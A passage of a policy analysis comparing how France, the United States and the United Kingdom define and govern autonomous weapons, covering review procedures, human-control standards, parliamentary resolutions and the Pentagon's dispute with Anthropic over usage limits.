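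An air-defence gun guarding a depot might track aircraft on a quiet day and wait for its crew to approve each shot. If 40 drones then arrive within two minutes, the crew has three seconds for each, and the commander might switch the gun to automatic. This is consistent with the 2021 opinion, which already let command assign engagement to a machine. A well-written employment framework could allow both modes and state when each applies. The commander can also switch back when the attack is over, which guideline 6 equally supports.

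The two texts differ on who may make the change and for how long. Under the 2021 opinion, the chain of command must expressly approve any new framework. If the gun's framework requires a person to approve each shot, removing that requirement creates a new framework, which the chain of command must approve. Under guideline 6, a delegate can raise the level of automation, and the committee does not say how junior the delegate may be. The lack of a time limit in guideline 6 matters even more. A saturation attack on a depot may last two minutes, but high-intensity combat can last for years, so a setting that a commander chose on the first night of a war could become the normal one.

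Guideline 6 also sets no upper limit on the autonomy setting. Under the 2021 opinion, a weapon with a setting that let it change its own rules of engagement would be fully autonomous even if nobody ever selected that setting. Guideline 6 is consistent with this as long as the highest setting stops short of full autonomy. The committee would have done well to say so, because adjustable weapons are the kind that worry Pribetich. He finds the French criterion excessively formal and expects states to build weapons that fall just under any threshold but can quickly be moved above it in a war. He compares these states, with reservations, to countries that stay just short of a nuclear weapon.

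Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Amendement n° AE1* that the guideline softens France's earlier refusal of total autonomy, which the new opinion does not explicitly repeat. They credit the observation to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French international relations institute Ifri. In the debate on the amendment, Saintoul went further and said that the committee's original position had excluded autonomy. This overstates the contrast, since the 2021 opinion accepted partially autonomous weapons that open fire. Pribetich supported the amendment but saw continuity between the two opinions.

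The text supports Pribetich's position on weapons. The committee presents the 2025 opinion as following on from the 2021 one, quotes it on legal review and withdraws none of it, and guideline 6 allows only people to change the level of automation. Saintoul's concern is better founded for other systems. The 2021 opinion did not cover targeting software, so the employment framework and the rule of approval in all circumstances never applied to it. The committee now allows this software an adjustable level of automation without those limits. Neither opinion would clearly prevent a staff in heavy fighting from letting the software send targets straight to gun crews.

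### Research with no forbidden subjects

The committee also loosened its wording on research. In 2021 it wanted a strict ethical framework and compliance checks to keep research from leading to weapons beyond human control. Paragraph 33 of the 2025 opinion states that the purpose and scope of research programmes must remain open "without stipulating any prohibitions". As in 2021, the reason is the need to prepare for what an enemy could use.

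Principle 5 still requires researchers to act responsibly and to reflect on the scope and possible consequences of their results. Reflection is weaker than a compliance check, because a team can reflect and then carry on. Suppose engineers propose to study software that adds new kinds of vehicle to its own target list. Under the 2021 wording, a reviewer could ask what would keep the work from becoming a weapon and could object to a poor answer. The reviewer can still ask this under paragraph 33, but has no ground for ruling out research on the subject.

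The newer wording is defensible, since nobody can list in advance which ideas an enemy will find useful, and the 2021 refusal to manufacture or export fully autonomous weapons still stands. But with software, research and manufacture are hard to separate. A laboratory that writes self-modifying targeting software to test a defence has already made the main part of the weapon, and loading it onto an existing drone might take an afternoon. The 2021 compliance checks are therefore worth keeping, and the 2025 opinion neither repeats nor cancels them.

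### A resolution in the National Assembly

On 5 May 2026, Pribetich, Anna Pic and the rest of the Socialist group filed a proposal for a European resolution, a text in which the National Assembly states a position on European affairs. The proposal called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and a common European position. The government does not have to follow such a resolution, and Pribetich described it to colleagues as an indication to the executive.

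The original proposal defined autonomy narrowly. In the passage quoted in Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026), an autonomous system can determine how it will act, and may even give itself a mission or depart from the original intention. This is close to the ethics committee's 2021 definition. The version that the European affairs committee adopted on 17 June, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026), uses the Geneva expert group's broader wording, under which a lethal autonomous weapon can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. It then exempts weapons with autonomous functions under human control and cites the ethics committee's distinction.

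Four drones that search a defined area for rocket launchers select and engage targets by themselves, so they meet the definition. Whether the exemption covers them depends on what counts as control. It does if the limits that a commander set before launch are enough. But the resolution calls for "effective" human control over every decision to use lethal force, and Pribetich gave that word a strict meaning. The person must understand the system and its limits well enough, be able to monitor it and detect its errors, have the time and means to intervene, and have the power to change, ignore or stop what it does. Drones whose radio link the enemy has jammed fail that test, although the 2021 opinion would allow them.

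Pribetich also describes the French category more strictly than the ethics committee does. In his report, partially autonomous weapons are acceptable when a human makes the final decision to engage, but the 2021 opinion lists engagement among the functions that command can assign to the machine. A deputy who relied on the report could believe that France already required human approval of each attack.

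This helps to explain how deputies with very different aims supported the same text. Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, of the centre-right group Horizons, backed it on condition that it preserved partial autonomy, which she considered essential for protecting soldiers. Laurent Mazaury, of the centrist group LIOT, called human control over lethal weapons non-negotiable. The Rassemblement national voted for it but regretted that a European doctrine would dilute the French position. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green, found French doctrine unclear on cases where the degree of automation would vary with circumstances. The resolution asks the government to publicly clarify its position on autonomy in lethal weapons, five years after the ethics committee tried to define it.

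Pribetich opposed a reference to "appropriate" human control and contrasted it with the effective human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems. The act excludes military AI. In 2025 the ethics committee welcomed that exclusion and warned that applying civilian rules to the ministry's personnel, finance and logistics software could obstruct operations. The deputies were therefore using a standard from a law whose application to defence the committee wanted to limit.

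Supporters of the resolution repeatedly cited Lavender, but the proposed treaty would not cover it, because Lavender neither selects and engages targets by itself nor carries a weapon. The foreign affairs committee narrowed the text further by adding "lethal" to the title. Pribetich (2026) explained in *Amendement n° AE20* that the broader title could have included non-lethal or support equipment. Saintoul wanted international rules for all military uses of AI and admitted that this might seem utopian. He obtained a milder sentence stating that regulating lethal autonomous weapons could lead to talks on automation in all weapon systems.

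The foreign affairs committee adopted the amended resolution on 15 July, with every vote cast in favour. It also added references to the 2025 opinion and to a declaration signed by 27 states in Paris in February 2025. The signatories promised not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. Under the Assembly's procedure, the committee's text becomes final without a vote of the full house unless someone asks for a debate within 15 clear days of its publication.

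### The human rights commission

The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), France's national human rights institution, independently advises the government and parliament. On 10 November 2026, six days before the review conference opened in Geneva, it added its own call for binding rules. Its declaration asked France to press the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to negotiate an additional protocol on autonomous weapons, and recommended what the protocol should contain (CNCDH, 2026). Each of the convention's existing protocols covers a type of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, but none yet covers autonomous weapons.

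The CNCDH gives priority to a treaty, whereas the ethics committee concentrated on what French forces should do and asked that any prohibition not cover partially autonomous weapons. The CNCDH's disagreement with the government is not mainly about whether to have rules. Pribetich counts France among the European states that have supported a binding instrument. The deputy Vincent Ledoux placed France in a middle group with Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, between countries that want an immediate ban and the United States, which considers existing law sufficient.

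The scope of a protocol is harder to settle. The CNCDH refers to autonomous weapons without the word "lethal", which the deputies had inserted four months earlier to narrow their text. A protocol without that word in its title could cover machines designed to injure people or disable vehicles, and France would have to decide whether its exemption for partially autonomous weapons applied to those too. France has some time to decide, since Loupia reports that the conference agreed only to prepare a text by 2028.

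## The United States: appropriate levels of human judgment

Unlike France, the United States does not refuse any class of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Instead, the Department of Defense requires senior officials to review many of these weapons, and it requires every weapon with autonomous functions to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Both rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, calls the revision the first major update of the policy.

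### The three definitions

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that selects and engages targets by itself after activation. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to engage.

An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A drone with a stop button does not meet this definition if the order to abort arrives too late, for example if the drone dives on its target for eight seconds and the order takes ten seconds to reach it.

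The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets, though the machine may rank them and determine when to fire. A homing missile fits this category only if its seeker finds the chosen target and nothing else, which depends heavily on how long the missile flies. A tank formation moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres during a 90-second flight, so the missile will probably find the formation the operator chose. If the missile circles for an hour first, the formation may be 20 kilometres away and other vehicles may have taken its place.

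The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy director, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. The French Defence Ethics Committee, by contrast, included cyber weapons that can kill. The directive probably also excludes headquarters software that only proposes targets, as the French opinion of 2021 does.

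### Why judgment and not control

The directive's central requirement is that the department design its weapons so that the people who command and operate them can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. It does not require a person to approve each engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. This is close to the French rule that command must assess the situation before assigning tasks to a machine.

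The directive doesn't explain why it uses the word "judgment" rather than "control", but the American government did in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. An operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strike the weapon recommends has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. People can also exercise a great deal of judgment without keeping control, as when an officer studies an area for two days and then launches a missile that nobody can recall.

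This is a good argument against treating a person's approval as sufficient, and the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's proposals show why it matters. It is less convincing as a reason to do without control after launch, because even careful judgment at 06:00 cannot take account of civilian cars that arrive at 06:15. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. The French employment framework has a similar purpose but requires command to define the limits for each mission. The American text refers instead to intentions, which are harder to check afterwards if nobody wrote them down.

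The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the 2018 paper, no single level of judgment suits every context, and the right level can vary by weapon, kind of warfare and even function within the same weapon.

### What commanders and operators must do

Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The military departments must certify that operators' training enables them to exercise judgment. They must also provide controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

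Combatant commanders must use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. For example, a naval gun might be exempt from the senior review because it only shoots at incoming missiles while a crew member supervises it. A commander who wants it to select the crews of small boats as targets must first get the senior officials' approval, even if the gun needs no new hardware.

In its definition of failure, the department says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not require the lowest possible risk of error, or avoiding risk by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The French, Australian and Japanese texts do not assign that task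 as clearly.

### The senior review, step by step

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that, like Israel's Harpy, searches for radars and dives on them without further approval. The project office first has to establish whether the munition needs a senior review. Four groups of weapons do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against urgent or massed attacks, and select only materiel as targets
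- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The Patriot would probably fit the second group when it defends a base in automatic mode, although Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The radar-hunting munition fits none of the groups because it attacks rather than defends. If the project office is unsure, the military department can ask a working group for advice. The working group's members come from the Defense Department's policy, legal, testing, acquisition, research and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

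Before formal development, three people must approve the munition: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They verify that the design allows people to exercise appropriate judgment and keeps engagements within the intended time and area. The design and the plan for using it must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The reviewers examine protection against tampering and cyberattack, the plans for testing and for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review. Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and finished a preliminary design, so the army may have spent a lot of money on prototypes by then.

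Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary as one of the three officials, who now require results rather than plans. The army must have shown that crews can exercise judgment with the controls, doctrine and training they will have. Testers must have assessed the munition under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool it. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring system must be in place to detect changes in data, surroundings or use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have completed their review. If the officials refuse approval, the army may not field the munition.

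A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. As with legal reviews in France, much depends on who decides whether a software update is substantial.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the review can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive still require designing the weapon for human judgment, testing it and reviewing its legality. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

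Outsiders know little about how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019. In January 2023 a department official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had. Perhaps no project had needed a review by then, or perhaps the department had approved some in secret. The 2023 revision made the procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and the new working group but no major new limits on development. Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These go to congressional committees, and the public may never see them.

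### The Defense Innovation Board and the five principles

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles. They began as advice from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of technology executives, academics and other outsiders then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The board approved its recommendations in October 2019, and the Secretary of Defense adopted a revised version in a memorandum of 21 February 2020.

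Under the department's version, personnel remain *responsible* for AI and exercise appropriate judgment and care. *Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, whereas the board had wanted steps to avoid it. *Traceable* means that relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its data and design. AI is *reliable* if it has well-defined uses and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.

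The *governable* principle matters most for control of a weapon in flight. The department must design AI that does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" a system in use that starts to behave in unintended ways. The board had referred to "human or automated" disengagement, but the department dropped those words, which leaves open whether a person or the machine switches the system off.

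For the loitering munition, this principle is firmer than the French guideline, which requires emergency deactivation only "if necessary". With a working link, an operator who sees the munition circling over the wrong valley could order it to break off. Without a link, the munition has to detect a problem itself, such as too much uncertainty in its estimated position, and then abandon the attack. Neither method helps much if the software misidentifies a weather radar as a military one with high confidence, because the software detects nothing unusual and the operator may not realise the mistake until the dive.

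### A loitering munition under American and French definitions

The American and French texts classify the same munition differently because they set the boundaries between their main categories at different points. The table shows four versions of the munition.

| Version of the munition | American class | Senior review | French class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one radar on the video, and the munition dives on it | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode | Remotely operated, or partially autonomous if it makes decisions of its own in the dive |
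| It selects any radar of a set model in a set area, while an operator watches and can stop it in time | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | Partially autonomous, if it has the required safeguards |
| The same, but without a radio link | Autonomous | Yes | Partially autonomous, if it has the required safeguards |
| Its software can add new kinds of target or enlarge the area, with no assessment by command | Autonomous | Yes | Fully autonomous, which France refuses |

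The United States treats a munition as fully autonomous if it picks the radar itself instead of leaving that choice to the operator. France sets a much higher threshold, requiring that the munition be able to change the rules it works under. American and French officials could therefore agree on every technical fact about the radio-silent version and still disagree about whether it is "partially" or fully autonomous.

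The American label triggers two rounds of senior approval. The French label brings a list of conditions, but the ethics committee's opinion is only advice and names no officials who must sign. The United States therefore has a more definite procedure, although its prohibition is less definite than France's. The version that enlarges its own area might well fail the American review, because the reviewers must verify that it stays within limits consistent with the commander's intentions. But if the commander intended it to enlarge its area, the reviewers would have no clear ground in the text for refusing it.

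Intention also matters for the first version in the table. Suppose the munition's software could select radars by itself, but the army intends to use it only with an operator choosing the targets. The exemption depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously, so the project office could argue that no review is necessary. If the manufacturer offers an autonomous selection mode that the army intends to use, even occasionally, the whole munition needs the review. The French committee is stricter because it considers what a weapon can do as well as how the army intends to use it.

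### The directive and the AI strategy in December 2026

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. The standards publisher GlobalSpec lists editions from 2012, 2017 and 2023, and none since. The Congressional Research Service treated the directive as current policy in April 2026. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The five principles remain in the directive's text, so they continue to apply to weapons.

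Much around the directive has changed. The department has used the additional name Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy, one of three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In a subsection on "Responsible AI", the department promises to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" and orders officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every contract for buying AI services.

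The "any lawful use" clause leaves Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but it changes who besides the department can set limits. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore cannot rely on its contract to keep the directive's safeguards in place.

The pressure to move faster has grown during the year. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the president's instruction in June. In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later the project's leaders issued a memo with deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Meanwhile, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control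 Association, 2026) notes that the department's budget request for the year would cut its operational test office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to set realistic test standards, and a review that follows every step in the flowchart can still be weak if too few testers are left to produce the evidence.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to an open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025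 to drop all usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive calls partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy, and accepts that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too (Amodei, 2026). He objects that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Amodei says Anthropic offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department did not accept. When the department sent new contract language in February, Anthropic said the new wording made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

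Amodei's term "partially autonomous" is narrower than the French one. A munition that searches an area for radars with no human in the loop would be fully autonomous in Amodei's sense, but partially autonomous in the French sense if it had the right safeguards.

The department's main argument was about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and insisted on access for every lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described an arrangement in which the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious concern if a commander actually had to do it during an attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable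 or alter its model during an operation. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created with saboteurs and hostile states in mind. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

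Two courts then reached opposite results on designations made under two different laws. In August the district judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On the evidence before her, the usage limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and took seriously the risk that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make operations fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November.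 In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

Neither ruling settles whether a model like Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The department is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about a possible future use. The department would have to put most such weapons through its own senior review before fielding them. If a weapon failed that review, Anthropic's restriction would have made no difference. If it passed, a supplier's contract would have blocked a weapon that three senior officials had judged sound. Anthropic can claim to know its model's failures better than those officials do, and they can reply that they know the operation and are accountable for it.

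### Update the definitions or keep them flexible

Because people still disagree about what "autonomous" means, Tan argues that the directive's definitions need an update, though not an overhaul. Even the Congressional Research Service mistakenly contrasts autonomous weapons with supervised ones, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous.

New software has also made the phrase "selected by an operator" less clear. If a program marks one vehicle among hundreds and an operator approves it within seconds, the weapon can pass as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review, even though the program has done nearly all the selecting. An updated definition could require that the operator have enough time and information to reject the proposed target. This would fit the government's own argument that pressing a button by reflex is not judgment.

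In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precise in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the senior review into law. Weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and intervene in or end the attack, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The record-keeping rule would cover something the French guidelines do not. The rules on supervision and intervention would be the larger change, because a munition that keeps radio silence while searching for radars could hardly meet them.

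Those who prefer the present wording can also cite that munition. Over an empty sea or a closed valley, a commander may be able to judge in advance everything the weapon could attack, and a rule requiring a permanent link would remove the weapon's main advantage while adding little protection. In a town, the same wording allows reviewers to insist on approval of every target. A flexible standard can be stricter than a fixed one where more people are at risk, but it can also be laxer. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened as long as the department does not disclose which weapons it has reviewed or what it required of them.

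The House Armed Services Committee preferred to leave more to the department. Its version of the bill, according to the Arms Control Association, requires the Pentagon to update the directive itself and consider many of the same issues. In the summer, the association was unsure whether the Senate committee's rules would pass Congress.

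## The United Kingdom: context-appropriate human involvement

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and officials decide case by case what that means. The phrase is at least as flexible as the American one. It comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied a strategy for military AI. The ministry has since issued a directive on how projects must handle ethical risk and begun building the Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to speed up attacks, from first detecting a target to assessing the damage.

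### Live supervision or limits set beforehand

The 2022 policy allows people either to supervise a weapon in real time while it operates or to control it by setting its operating parameters, such as where, when and at what it may fire. The ministry argues that demanding live supervision everywhere could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". Its example is a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot.

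The ministry also opposes weapons that lack meaningful human involvement "throughout their lifecycle", and it expects designers and testers to solve some problems before a weapon reaches its crew. This resembles Australia's idea that control builds up in stages.

The ship is the easiest case, because its crew knows roughly what will attack it and few civilians are nearby. The ministry doesn't explain what involvement would suit a munition that searches a town for an afternoon, or who could overrule an officer who thought a list of permitted targets was enough. The phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" does exclude a weapon for which nobody has set any limits, so Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* goes too far in calling it "vague to the point of meaninglessness". But two careful officials applying it could reach opposite decisions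 about the same munition.

Limits set beforehand also work only if the weapon can detect whether it is within them. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, one theory discussed in the Latvian military was that jamming had sent the drones off course and that they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, an order naming the correct target did not prevent the drones from hitting the wrong one.

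Japan's reviewers can cancel a project at the concept stage, whereas the British ministry prefers not to filter out ideas "when they are still on the drawing board". It compares AI to electricity, noting that engineers who plan a large electrical system start with what they want it to do and deal with safety during design and manufacture. The ministry thinks that limits fixed at the start would be arbitrary and soon out of date. That concern is reasonable for fast-moving technology, but AI can be used to select targets and electricity cannot. A ministry that discovers a fundamental problem after three years of development will also be reluctant to write off the money.

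The ministry is more cautious in other passages. It denies that "more autonomous" necessarily means "more capable", and it calls human-machine teaming, in which people and software share the work, its "default approach to AI adoption".

### The five principles

The policy's five ethical principles apply to all military AI, from payroll software to missiles. The first, *human-centricity*, requires the armed forces to assess a system's effects on everyone it affects, and the Ministry of Defence expressly includes the targets of military action, who must be "treated with respect". The French Defence Ethics Committee, by contrast, based its refusal of fully autonomous weapons partly on the dignity of French soldiers. A critic of autonomous targeting could cite the British wording, but it leaves open whether it is disrespectful to let a machine select a person to attack, and it lets officials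 take military necessity into account.

*Responsibility* means that identified people answer for a system's outcomes and that someone has defined how they control it. Under this principle, the duty holder (the person who manages a risk to life) should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". This is the policy's most demanding condition, and an officer could cite it to refuse a weapon.

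*Understanding* requires the people who work with a system to know enough about it for their role. The ministry accepts that nobody can fully explain some machine-learning software, but it wants to be able to audit either the software or its outputs. *Bias and harm mitigation* covers unintended harm, including harm that appears only after the software has learned something new or moved to a new setting. *Reliability* requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, with regular tests of whether they still perform within acceptable limits. The ministry gives no figure for an acceptable error rate.

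### A ban without a definition

In an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not plan to develop any. It does not define full or partial autonomy, and it expects international agreement on such definitions to be difficult. It would rather build "norms of use", shared standards for how armed forces use these weapons, and identify the characteristics that would make a weapon inherently unable to comply with humanitarian law.

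*Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report by a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, criticised this gap. The committee found that the government had fallen short of its aspiration to be ambitious, safe and responsible, and it wanted an operational definition of autonomous weapons so that Britain could make policy and negotiate on a clear basis. It proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification and engagement. The second definition is close to the French one, but the first is much broader than France's and would include the Harpy, because the weapon need not be able to change its own rules.

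The UK government declined to adopt a definition and, in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, emphasised work with allies on norms and standards for military AI. Declining to adopt a definition avoids the problem Pribetich foresaw, that weapons would be built to fall just outside it. But a state that renounces a class of weapon still needs some way to tell which weapons belong to that class.

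In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted by the Financial Times, the government came close to defining fully autonomous weapons, describing them as those that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". This makes the British ban circular. If officials decide that setting an area and a time limit is appropriate involvement for a certain munition, the munition is not fully autonomous and the ban does not apply. France's definition is narrow, but an engineer can check whether a drone's software is able to rewrite its rules of engagement, whereas checking the British criterion requires knowing what the ministry considers appropriate.

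The ministry does now have a working description of an autonomous *system*, whether or not it is a weapon. The earlier description required the system to understand what its commanders intended, a high threshold that Taddeo and Blanchard criticised. In 2024 the ministry replaced that requirement with one that the system act on high-level goals set by people. A drone told to find and destroy howitzers in a certain valley easily meets the new description.

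### Joint Service Publication 936

The description appears in Joint Service Publication 936, a directive whose first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive turns the five principles into instructions, distinguishing what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and applies from early research to disposal. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images or proposes courses of action, and therefore includes the targeting software that France's 2021 opinion leaves out.

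Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that all its AI projects have proper checks. When a system moves to another organisation, that organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's board sends an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

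The project team must assess ethical risk at the outset and again whenever a material change alters the risk. It rates the likelihood and the impact together, and the rating determines who approves the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committees on joint requirements and investments |
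| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

AI in "kinetic effects", which includes weapons, merits special attention, but the ministry's central AI policy unit must see such a project only if the ethical risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department has to own it. In the United States, an attacking munition that selects its own targets goes to three senior officials because of the kind of weapon it is. In Britain, the army could give the same munition ethical approval itself if it assessed the risk as moderate. Lawyers would still have to review the munition under Article 36.

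Teams must rate the *residual* risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards "are in place and working as intended". This is a weakness because the safeguard is often a person. If a program is wrong about one target in 20 and an officer catches nine in ten of its mistakes, about one approved target in 200 will be wrong. If the officer is rushed and catches only a third, about one in 30 will be wrong. The team could assume the first figure, obtain a moderate rating and never bring the second to a minister's attention. The rating is sound only if somebody has measured how well officers check under pressure. The method for calculating the rating is in the directive's second part, which is not public.

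Several of the directive's other rules are stronger than their counterparts abroad. If a system has more than one mode or level of autonomy, the team must analyse the effects on people in every mode. A naval gun with an automatic setting needs an assessment of that setting even if the crew expects to use it rarely. The American exemption, by contrast, depends on the mode that the department intends to use. The team must also show which functions belong to people and which to the machine, and that this division leaves no gap in accountability. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must take it out of use until the right level of the ministry has reviewed it. Officers must also be satisfied that foreign AI used by British forces meets British policy. This rule would not have covered the American Patriot battery that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003, because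 British forces were not using it.

The ministry presents the directive's requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to meet the requirements. Teams may also tailor requirements that do not fit their project, if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive does not list forbidden systems, because the ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but it thinks this is unlikely.

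Putting the directive into practice has been slow. The Ministry of Defence reported on the senior officers' work in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), and on the report's web page it called the findings the start of a journey. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the directive's requirements and the practical difficulties of applying them. The gap between the directive and practice matters more now than it did in 2024 because the ministry is buying faster. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry promises that its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will bring a "fundamentally new approach" to fielding AI. Drone Wars UK reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the taskforce has £100 million and ministerial exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. If those exemptions extend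 to the investment committee, a project with a major ethical risk could lose one of the bodies meant to examine it.

### The advisory panel

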